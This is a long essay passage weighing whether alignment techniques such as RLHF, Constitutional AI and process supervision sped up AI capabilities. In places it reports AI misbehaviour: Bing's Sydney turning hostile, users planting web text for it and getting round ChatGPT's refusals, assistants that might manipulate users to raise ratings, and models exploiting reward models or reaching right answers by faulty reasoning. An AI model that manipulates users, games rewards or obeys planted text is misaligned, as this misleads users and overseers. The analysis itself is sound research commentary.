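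Christiano also objected that large estimates of this kind give out too much credit. If GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and good chips each got as much credit for investment in AI as Habryka gave ChatGPT, he said, the total would far exceed the investment they were supposed to explain. He later pointed out a flaw in this argument. It adds up the causes' effects, but if the causes are independent, only their variances add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter gave the example of two founders who each would have failed without the other. Each one's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so together they get credit for two companies.

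The table also combines the effects of different causes. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes RLHF's share of his estimate at least 4 to 8 weeks. If supervised training would have done about as well, as Christiano believes, RLHF's share is close to zero. The effect of Christiano's own work is smaller still, since he was one of many people involved. He guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which agrees with his estimate of a few days.

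### Supervised training as a substitute

Comparing two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, comes close to a direct test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI made both from GPT-3.5. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model and released it only days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two.

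Users disagreed about how much ChatGPT improved on earlier models. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 but found the next step much less clear. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive, then tried ChatGPT on its first day and found it much better at dialogue. ChatGPT differed in other ways too, including the conversations in its training data and apparently a longer memory for what the user had already typed. OpenAI warned that it might have trained different models on different data.

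The comparison has a bigger flaw as a test of what would have happened without RLHF, because text-davinci-002 was also trained using human feedback, in the form of reviewers' ratings. Some people in the thread counted this kind of training as reinforcement learning. If so, text-davinci-002 shows that developers could have skipped the reward model and its complicated training, but not that they could have done without human judgements of a model's answers.

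Schulman came to a similar conclusion in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024. He thought someone outside OpenAI who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT, though it would not have been trivial. He said a single round of training on human-written dialogues would not have been enough, because even a capable model has trouble fitting such data perfectly. The developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and the model learned from the edited versions.

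Schulman's view is the best evidence on this point, since he ran the project and had no obvious reason to play down reinforcement learning, his speciality. It supports Christiano on the size of the gap and Habryka on how difficult the alternative would have been. A later experiment at Meta is more favourable to Christiano. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, but the base models differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Carefully chosen examples can make a good assistant once the base model is strong enough, but the experiment does not show how such an assistant would have handled millions of users trying to make it misbehave.

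### Sydney and the problem of bad answers

In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing search chatbot, internally named Sydney. Users found that in long conversations it could become hostile or declare its love for them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as new evidence for his side. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had used the next best method for a few months and produced something Habryka called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

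One commenter thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find, which was not possible with ChatGPT at the time.

Disclosures from OpenAI and Microsoft make Sydney even weaker evidence. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing ran on a next-generation model that Microsoft had customised for search and that incorporated advances from ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the model was GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and that OpenAI made the first fine-tuned versions using its full instruction-following process, including reinforcement learning. He said those versions impressed everyone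 but would "sometimes give you pretty unhinged outputs". An early GPT-4 could therefore behave like Sydney even after RLHF, so Sydney's behaviour doesn't show how Microsoft trained it.

Microsoft also kept the chatbot online by limiting conversations to five exchanges, since the worst behaviour came late in long ones. It then gradually raised the limit. Christiano expected companies to find crude fixes like this if they didn't have RLHF.

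Still, a commenter in the discussion of Sydney made a better argument for Habryka's view than his original one. The commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. If so, average scores on ordinary tasks would understate RLHF's commercial value. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, the blog Astral Codex Ten described a familiar routine in which a company releases a chatbot, journalists trick it into saying something racist, and the company recalls it or promises to do better. Two weeks before the launch, Meta had taken down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of complaints about its false and offensive output.

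OpenAI relied mainly on RLHF to avoid that fate. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that ChatGPT learned to refuse many requests just from its training on human preferences. Supervised training can also teach refusals, and users found ways around ChatGPT's refusals within days. But even a modest improvement could matter a great deal if it lets a cautious company release a product it would otherwise have withheld.

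### Whether others would have built it

Christiano thought someone else would obviously have built something like RLHF, most likely Schulman. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano believed he would have tried it without encouragement from the safety team. Habryka was unconvinced by this example, because he believed Schulman cared about safety and might not have pursued RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

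Later events partly support each of them. Schulman told Patel that he had changed the direction of his team's work after GPT-3, as Christiano said. He traced ChatGPT to an earlier project on answering questions by browsing the web, whose users kept wanting to ask follow-ups. But when Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus more on alignment. He seems to have had both motives, as Christiano did.

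Habryka said he would find it more convincing to see RLHF teams at organisations unconnected to Christiano's. There were few by late 2022. Anthropic had one, but several of its founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior researchers, had started OpenAI's team for training language models on human feedback before moving to DeepMind. Google had good chatbots, but it had trained LaMDA by supervised methods. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in July 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that the technique worked.

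The record therefore doesn't show that anyone else was about to discover RLHF independently, or that chatbots would have been delayed until someone did. Without the safety team's work, RLHF for language models might well have arrived a year or two later. A delay that long in useful chatbots is much less likely, because Schulman thought supervised training could have come close, and Google already had a conversational model that it had chosen not to release widely. Christiano expected the public to discover what language models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT's. This is a good argument that releasing ChatGPT made only a small difference, but not that RLHF did, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

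### What happened to investment

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, although the two companies had been discussing one since at least October, before ChatGPT came out. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after seeing the UBS estimate of its users.

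Stanford University's *AI Index* recorded about $25 billion of private investment in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) in 2023, roughly eight times as much as in 2022. If ChatGPT caused half of the rise, it moved about $11 billion, close to Habryka's first guess. But private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly that year, so investors probably diverted much of this money from other kinds of AI. This weakens the case for $10 billion in extra investment, but it fits Habryka's claim that the money he had in mind would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending.

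Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and around $400 billion in 2025. In early 2026, they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year, much of it on data centres for AI. At this growth rate of almost 60% a year, bringing the whole boom forward by one month raises each year's spending by about 4%, or about $24 billion in 2026. A one-month shift is within Christiano's range for ChatGPT. A very large sum of money and a rather short time can therefore describe the same effect, and Christiano was right to ask how far forward the investment had moved.

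Investors kept spending for more than three years because the models kept improving and customers kept paying. Surprise at a chatbot would not have sustained spending for that long. This fits Christiano's view that the underlying technology matters more than any single product. But each company also spent because its rivals did, which is what Habryka feared. The investment totals can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict a rise after 2022.

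### Whether a delay would have helped

Christiano also argued that even if avoiding RLHF had slowed AI, faster progress later would have cancelled most of the benefit. People would have underestimated AI for longer and invested less, then caught up quickly once they discovered their mistake. AI researchers call this sort of stored-up potential an overhang. Christiano thought the sudden change would also be more dangerous than a gradual one.

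Christiano gave the example of training an AI system powerful enough to transform society, which he would much rather cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If companies are used to spending only $1 billion, an alarmed or excited government or large company can multiply the budget by ten almost at once. If they already spend $10 billion, the next tenfold increase takes $100 billion, which few can find quickly. He also expected most useful safety research to happen late, when researchers could study systems that actually deceived people or cheated in training. On this view, early delay adds time when there is little to study, and a sudden catch-up then takes time away when there is a lot.

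One commenter objected that people who became alarmed might decide not to rush. The argument assumes they would catch up as fast as they could, which is likely under competition but not certain. The overhang is also smaller than it looks. Better chips and algorithms may accumulate while nobody is building large models, but data centres, power stations and chip factories mostly do not, because companies build them only when they expect customers. Part of any delay would therefore have lasted. Christiano said "most" of the benefit would disappear but didn't show how he arrived at that, and by his own figures only a few weeks are at stake.

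Whether those weeks matter depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm and might even be good, because so few people in 2018 were working to reduce the risks of AI. His argument holds if concern about AI moves forward along with AI itself. Governments did start to pay attention after ChatGPT, but laws and institutions take years to develop whenever they start. If powerful AI comes a week sooner and a treaty takes just as long to negotiate, the week is lost from the period just before powerful AI arrives, when time to prepare is most valuable.

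Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries about a different overhang. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, which would outperform people at almost every task.) Alignment makes systems acceptable to customers, governments and the press, so companies keep building stronger ones. The same systems could help design pathogens or other weapons if someone removed the safeguards, and Nielsen thinks this hidden danger grows faster than institutions can respond. Releasing a polite chatbot helps with Christiano's fear that people will be slow to notice what AI can do, but it may worsen the problem Nielsen fears, which is that well-behaved products will keep people from noticing AI's most dangerous abilities.

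### Basic methods first

Christiano claimed that RLHF's main benefit was to prepare the way for harder alignment work, such as debate. By building it, safety researchers would learn which of its predicted failures were real and how to get complicated ideas working. He thought a safety community that avoided anything useful to AI companies might do no engineering at all, and would then be badly prepared when engineering was needed.

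A commenter pointed out that if somebody else would have built RLHF anyway, as Christiano also argued, the safety team's work achieved nothing, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right, but this applies to the harm as much as to the benefit. If the team brought RLHF forward by a year, it gave alignment researchers their foundation and companies their product method a year early.

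The defence then depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time, and Christiano conceded much on this point. He had expected debate and related methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and began to work only later, so the team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that suited small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the work. His remaining arguments are that the work provided practical experience and that it was good to steer developers early towards a flexible method whose goals they can change. These benefits are real but much smaller than a head start on debate would have been.

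The commenter who had questioned whether the work achieved anything also compared part of Christiano's programme to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano wanted to train weak AI systems that behave well until they can overpower a weak overseer, and then examine what happens. He replied that such a weak system poses no danger outside the laboratory. He accepted that outsiders should have some say over experiments that do carry real risk, since researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

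### Alignment as product development

Jessica Dai, who was not part of the debate over how many weeks RLHF had sped up AI, wrote in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that financial incentives often turned alignment into "product development in disguise". RLHF adjusts a product to suit people's reactions to it, much as companies have long done with focus groups. Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the values that OpenAI and Anthropic chose, are sensible for a chatbot and also make good advertising. Dai found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main directions in alignment research were so well suited to building better products.

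Some of this coincidence has an innocent explanation. Christiano and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. Product teams and safety teams both want a system that does what people ask, so their methods are bound to overlap. But Dai's point about incentives, which applies the selection reading to research budgets, concerns what happened afterwards. Once a company has customers, it has a reason to fund the parts of alignment that please them and neglect the rest, whatever its researchers originally wanted.

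Dai's other criticism was that RLHF makes a chatbot sound good without changing what the underlying model can do or has learned. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both produced a shy, studious girl called Mei with demanding parents. Christiano had already answered a related worry, that RLHF hides problems which people would otherwise solve properly. He wrote that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them, and that companies without it would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. If Dai is right, though, RLHF looks worse on balance, because it would have the same commercial effect but a smaller safety benefit.

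*Is AI alignment on track?* (2023) takes a much more favourable view of alignment research but reaches a harsher conclusion. It argues that base models were useless to nearly everyone, that RLHF made them fit for wide use, and that poor alignment may now be the main thing holding AI back. It says that ChatGPT and Claude would not exist without RLHF, and raises the question of whether it might be time to pause alignment research. The claim about ChatGPT goes too far, since Schulman thought that repeated supervised training could have produced a similar model. The claim that alignment limits what companies can deploy is better supported, and does not depend on RLHF being irreplaceable.

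Nielsen made the general version of the charge in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), calling practical alignment work "accelerationist". He admired Christiano's honesty but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. Christiano later added the estimate of a few days to his post, partly in response. Nielsen's 2025 essay calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", the kind companies will pay for because it makes their systems attractive. He thinks this leaves too little work on safety that nobody can sell, such as stopping the spread of easy recipes for weapons.

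A speed-up of only days or weeks would still concern Nielsen, because he expects the pattern to repeat with every new generation of models. Twenty methods that each saved two weeks would bring powerful AI forward by about nine months, if their effects added up. Christiano generally expected a smaller total. Safety researchers were a small share of the people working on AI, and most of them were not trying to speed it up, so the progress they caused by accident should be a small part of the whole. He allowed that particular cases could be exceptions. He also thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train language models at all, rather than their work on RLHF.

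## Methods for supervising work that people cannot easily check

RLHF needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they often can't when the work is too long, too technical or deliberately misleading. Two methods simpler than debate had produced results by 2022. In AI feedback, a model judges answers by principles that people have written. In process supervision, the judge marks each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. Developers soon used both to make models more helpful or better at mathematics, so both are open to the same criticism as RLHF.

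### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers gave four reasons for developing *Constitutional AI*. They expected models to match or exceed human ability at some tasks, so they wanted to learn how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. They also wanted their assistant to stop dodging sensitive questions. Because tens of thousands of human labels are hard to summarise, they wanted training goals that outsiders could read. Finally, they wanted to change those goals without collecting new labels each time, which would also be useful to product teams.

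The method starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless.

1. The model answers prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these and another model wrote 140,335. When someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers show the model its own answer and ask for a critique based on one of 16 written principles, which they draw at random. The model replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
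3. The model rewrites its answer in light of the critique, and now advises against the break-in. It goes through the critique and revision four times for each prompt.
4. The researchers train a base model on the revised answers, together with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
5. The new model gives two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both and judges them by another principle, for example which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
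6. These judgements train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

In the fifth step, the feedback model gives a probability for each answer instead of a plain choice. If it gives answer A a probability *p*, and *d* is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss becomes

loss = −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*)

This is smallest when σ(*d*) = *p*. A probability of 0.8 pushes the two scores towards a difference of about 1.4, and a probability of 0.5 pushes them towards being equal. When the researchers let the feedback model reason aloud first, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, and the assistant trained on its judgements gave more extreme answers. They fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the target difference below about 0.4.

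The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. At one minute each, a person would need about 3,000 hours to make the AI's comparisons, and would have to start again whenever the developer changed its definition of harmful. With AI feedback, the developer rewrites a few sentences of the principles and runs the model again. When overtrained versions of the assistant scolded users or told them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", rewording the principles seemed to help.

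Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never dodged a question. The test somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that avoided the subject, while the older human labels came from a period when crowdworkers had rewarded avoidance. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness, which the researchers could also have taught by paying for new human labels.

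The critiques mattered less than the method's description suggests. They were often inaccurate or overstated, and the large models' revisions scored about as well without them. AI feedback became valuable to developers because researchers discovered that a model's comparisons were good enough to train on.

### From principles to marking schemes

Anthropic used AI judges only for harmlessness and kept human judges for helpfulness, but DeepSeek later used AI judges for helpfulness as well. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek averaged the results, kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model on them. The last stage of training, which used this reward model, raised R1's score on AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and on ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. Both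 benchmarks also use AI models to judge which answers are better, and DeepSeek had borrowed ArenaHard's format for its own judging prompts, so human users may have noticed a smaller improvement.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because more training led the model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. One remedy is to replace a single overall impression with a list of specific criteria, called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a reward built from *k* criteria, where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the criterion's weight:

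*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

Suppose a user with chest pain asks whether to take ibuprofen. A rubric might give five points for urging the user to get medical help at once, three for explaining that ibuprofen won't treat a heart attack, and two for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. A rubric whose only criterion is matching a known solution gives the usual reward for mathematics problems. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to work that no program can check, such as medical advice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists several projects that use them this way and applies the idea to images.

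Rubric-based methods resemble Constitutional AI because both have a model apply written standards, but the case that they descend directly from it is weaker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists Constitutional AI among the early examples of rubrics, alongside two methods for evaluating models, but describes these lines of work as otherwise independent. Teachers were also using marking schemes long before AI companies were. One link does come from safety work. In 2024, OpenAI trained models to refuse harmful requests properly by having a model check answers against short yes-or-no statements, a method the paper also classes as a rubric.

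Constitutional AI probably led developers to adopt rubric rewards sooner by showing early that AI judgements could replace human ones in training. But asking GPT-4 to grade answers was easy to think of once the model was available in 2023. AI feedback also made labelling cheaper for every developer, including those with little money for it. If that let more companies compete, it may have sped up the field more by lowering the cost of entry than by improving any one company's model.

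### The safety case for process supervision

An assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction ratings over many conversations may learn to steer users towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* to explain how rewarding outcomes can go wrong. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action earns no extra reward for later changing the user's tastes. The assistant may still influence people, but training no longer encourages it to.

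Process supervision also favours reasoning that people can follow. A model trained only on results may find a strategy that works but nobody understands, and people would struggle to notice if that strategy relied on deception. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, had argued for process supervision in a blog post earlier in 2022.

The drawback is that the judge has to understand the work. Only an expert can judge each decision in a computer chip's layout, whereas anyone with the right instruments can measure how much power the chip uses. Uesato and colleagues suggest that amplification or debate could help the judge.

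### The experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers and also paid people to look for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. The faulty steps were more interesting for safety because checking only the final answer would miss them.

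Some models learned from human-written solutions, which supervise every step. Others produced their own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution reached the right answer, while a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. The process reward model learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people who had marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

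| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
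| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on full solutions and needed at most four tokens of human supervision per problem instead of hundreds, but the reasoning was worse. One solution contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct number of face masks. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row falls to 7.9% if both raters must find a fault and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

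Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions matched people's step labels more often (85% of the time) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that mathematics may be a special case, since a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, whereas manipulating a user may well improve the user's rating.

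In DeepMind's work, process supervision had an alignment tax close to zero in performance, plus the cost of the labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024), which OpenAI released in May 2023, used GPT-4 before any RLHF, a harder set of competition problems called MATH, and far more human labour. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The process reward model then scored each solution by multiplying together the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.17.

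GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each method picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the three methods scored 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the type of feedback wasn't the only difference between them. Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by having the large process reward model label identical training sets for much smaller models. Step-by-step supervision again did better than outcome supervision. Its advantage shrank when they stopped rewarding solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and they attribute the rest to the step labels, which mark exactly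 where a solution first went wrong. They think DeepMind got its result because a small amount of step-by-step feedback does about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

### A negative alignment tax

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". OpenAI hoped this would lead more developers to adopt the method, and Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar argument for RLHF.

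The claim covers performance but not money. A program can check a final answer for almost nothing, but for process supervision OpenAI had to recruit mathematics and physics PhD students and pay them a little more than a teaching assistant earns. Hunter Lightman said in a talk that harder problems would need labellers with rarer skills, and he called human data "linear" in cost (Lightman, 2023, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*). If the tax includes cost, a developer whose problems have answers a program can check may reasonably see process supervision as the more expensive option.

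The experiment also did not test the whole safety case. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use their reward model to train GPT-4, only to choose among solutions it had already written, so they could not see whether rewarding good steps makes a model's reasoning more honest or easier to follow. A person who shared *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* on LessWrong similarly objected that the results concerned capabilities and were relevant to safety only by analogy.

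It is also doubtful that this was safety research. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, was a co-author, but Lightman belonged to a team called MathGen, which aimed to make language models better at hard reasoning. In his talk, he discusses alignment last, after the results and data collection methods. Safety is a much more plausible motive for DeepMind's paper, and that paper's results gave developers less reason to adopt the method.

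### The people behind OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, meaning a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long line of thought before it answers. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI said that reasoning helped the model follow safety policies but could also enable dangerous uses. If o1 grew out of process supervision, the method contributed to one of the largest advances in capabilities since ChatGPT.

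OpenAI credits 21 people as foundational contributors to o1. Leike is not among them, but eight people who worked on or helped with the earlier papers are. Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and three others are thanked there for their help. Francis Song co-wrote the DeepMind paper.

Some of the people who worked on the method also worked on o1, so o1's makers knew about it, but this does not show that they used it. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from soon after the release, Lightman recalled building "various different bespoke systems" for mathematics before o1. An early model trained with o1's method then scored higher than all of them. When it got stuck, it also stopped and looked for another approach, which he had not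 expected from a language model. His account sounds more like a departure from the earlier work than an extension of it, though the three researchers said little about how the training worked. OpenAI has not published how it rewarded o1 during training, and it may have scored individual steps for part of that training.

The other available accounts differ. *Jakub and Szymon*, by Altman, credits the initial ideas to Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, together with Sutskever and Lukasz Kaiser. Of the four, only Sutskever co-wrote the process supervision paper. Digital Trends relayed a report by Reuters that o1 resembled the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 Stanford method in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues had used the same method for their models that learned only from final answers. If Reuters was right, the method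 in their DeepMind experiment most similar to o1's was one they had included for comparison, and it produced the worst reasoning.

### DeepSeek's use of outcome rewards

DeepSeek published much more about its training. It gave R1-Zero, the first version of R1, no human examples of reasoning. The model tried each problem 16 times and earned a reward for reaching the right answer, plus another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

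*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and only correctness counts, each right attempt gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of a right attempt more likely and every token of a wrong attempt less likely. A faulty step in a right answer is therefore reinforced as much as the sound steps around it, a problem that process supervision was meant to solve.

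R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Like o1, it began to check its work and start again. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, but gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it did so because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and it is hard to judge whether each one is correct. DeepSeek also found that models learn to exploit a process reward model, and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates training.

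DeepSeek's team knew process supervision well. Peiyi Wang, one of two researchers whom the company credits with showing that outcome rewards could produce long reasoning, had earlier led the development of Math-Shepherd, a well-known way to train process reward models. Wang's background makes it less likely that DeepSeek gave up on process supervision too early for lack of interest. DeepSeek's experience shows that a company with a strong base model and enough checkable problems could build a reasoning model without rewarding individual steps, though it doesn't reveal what OpenAI did.

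Process supervision's counterfactual effect on reasoning models looks small. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the approach spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. Those companies knew that o1 worked, and would have taken longer without that knowledge. But Cobbe had been training reward models on school mathematics since 2021, before OpenAI took up process supervision, and his team would presumably have kept working on reasoning with or without a safety argument.

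Lightman and colleagues certainly gave other developers a standard benchmark, MATH-500. They moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into their training data and kept 500 for evaluation, and those 500 became the benchmark. R1 scored 97.3% on it.

### What became of process supervision

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon automated them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a model completes a partly finished solution many times and the last step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. This costs less than human labeling and gives detailed feedback, but it no longer measures whether a person would approve of the step. An assistant that manipulated its users would score well if manipulation led to good ratings. Automating the labels thus kept the performance benefits of process supervision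 but lost much of the safety case, as the selection reading would predict.

Even the cheaper version has not replaced outcome rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues report in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on final answers, and that scores for individual steps are often noisy. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models often fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Researchers continue to work on these models because feedback on each step can make learning more efficient. *VeriGate* (2026) is designed to gain that efficiency while limiting how far a model can exploit the scores, and *PRO-Step* (2026) extends step-by-step scoring to systems that look up documents as they reason.

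OpenAI's negative alignment tax therefore depended on the comparison. In 2023, process supervision was better at picking good solutions from a fixed model. By 2025, developers had a cheaper way to improve the model, and having people approve each step looked like a burden again. This is a problem for the inherence reading because the safety benefit did not keep its commercial value.

Developers still give up some performance for readable reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow, so DeepSeek added a reward for reasoning in a single language when it trained R1. DeepSeek found in tests that the reward slightly lowered performance, but accepted this small alignment tax because people preferred the result and customers could see the improvement.

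Researchers are again studying models that reach right answers through faulty reasoning, a problem that Uesato and colleagues had measured earlier. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that solve difficult science problems by guessing an answer and checking that it fits, without deriving it. It conjectures that outcome rewards cause this, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof, and proposes penalising bad reasoning during training. Nobody has yet run the controlled experiment that would confirm the cause. If the conjecture is right, process supervision is needed to correct a problem created by outcome-based training, the same training that had made it look unnecessary.

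## Interpretability research used to design and train models

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to try to work out which parts of the network do what. RLHF, AI feedback and process supervision instead rely on judgments of what the model writes. Many interpretability researchers are motivated by safety, because a model's inner workings might reveal a dangerous tendency that doesn't show in its answers.

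The same knowledge could help developers build more capable models. An engineer who understands how a network performs a task may be able to design a more efficient component for it. A developer who can predict what a model will learn from its data can remove bad examples before a full training run. If a model's activations show that it has made something up, developers can also use them to compute a reward for training. The effect on architecture has the longest public record because two design teams documented which interpretability research they used.

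### Induction heads

Most large language models are transformers, networks built around a component called an attention head. An attention head picks out some of the earlier tokens in a text and copies information from them to the current one. Researchers at Anthropic had found pairs of heads in small transformers that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for such heads in larger models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They hoped that understanding these structures would help them address current safety problems and anticipate future ones.

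Suppose a model has read the five tokens below and has to predict the sixth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | m | 4 | q | 9 | m |
| Label added by the first head | none | after m | after 4 | after q | after 9 |

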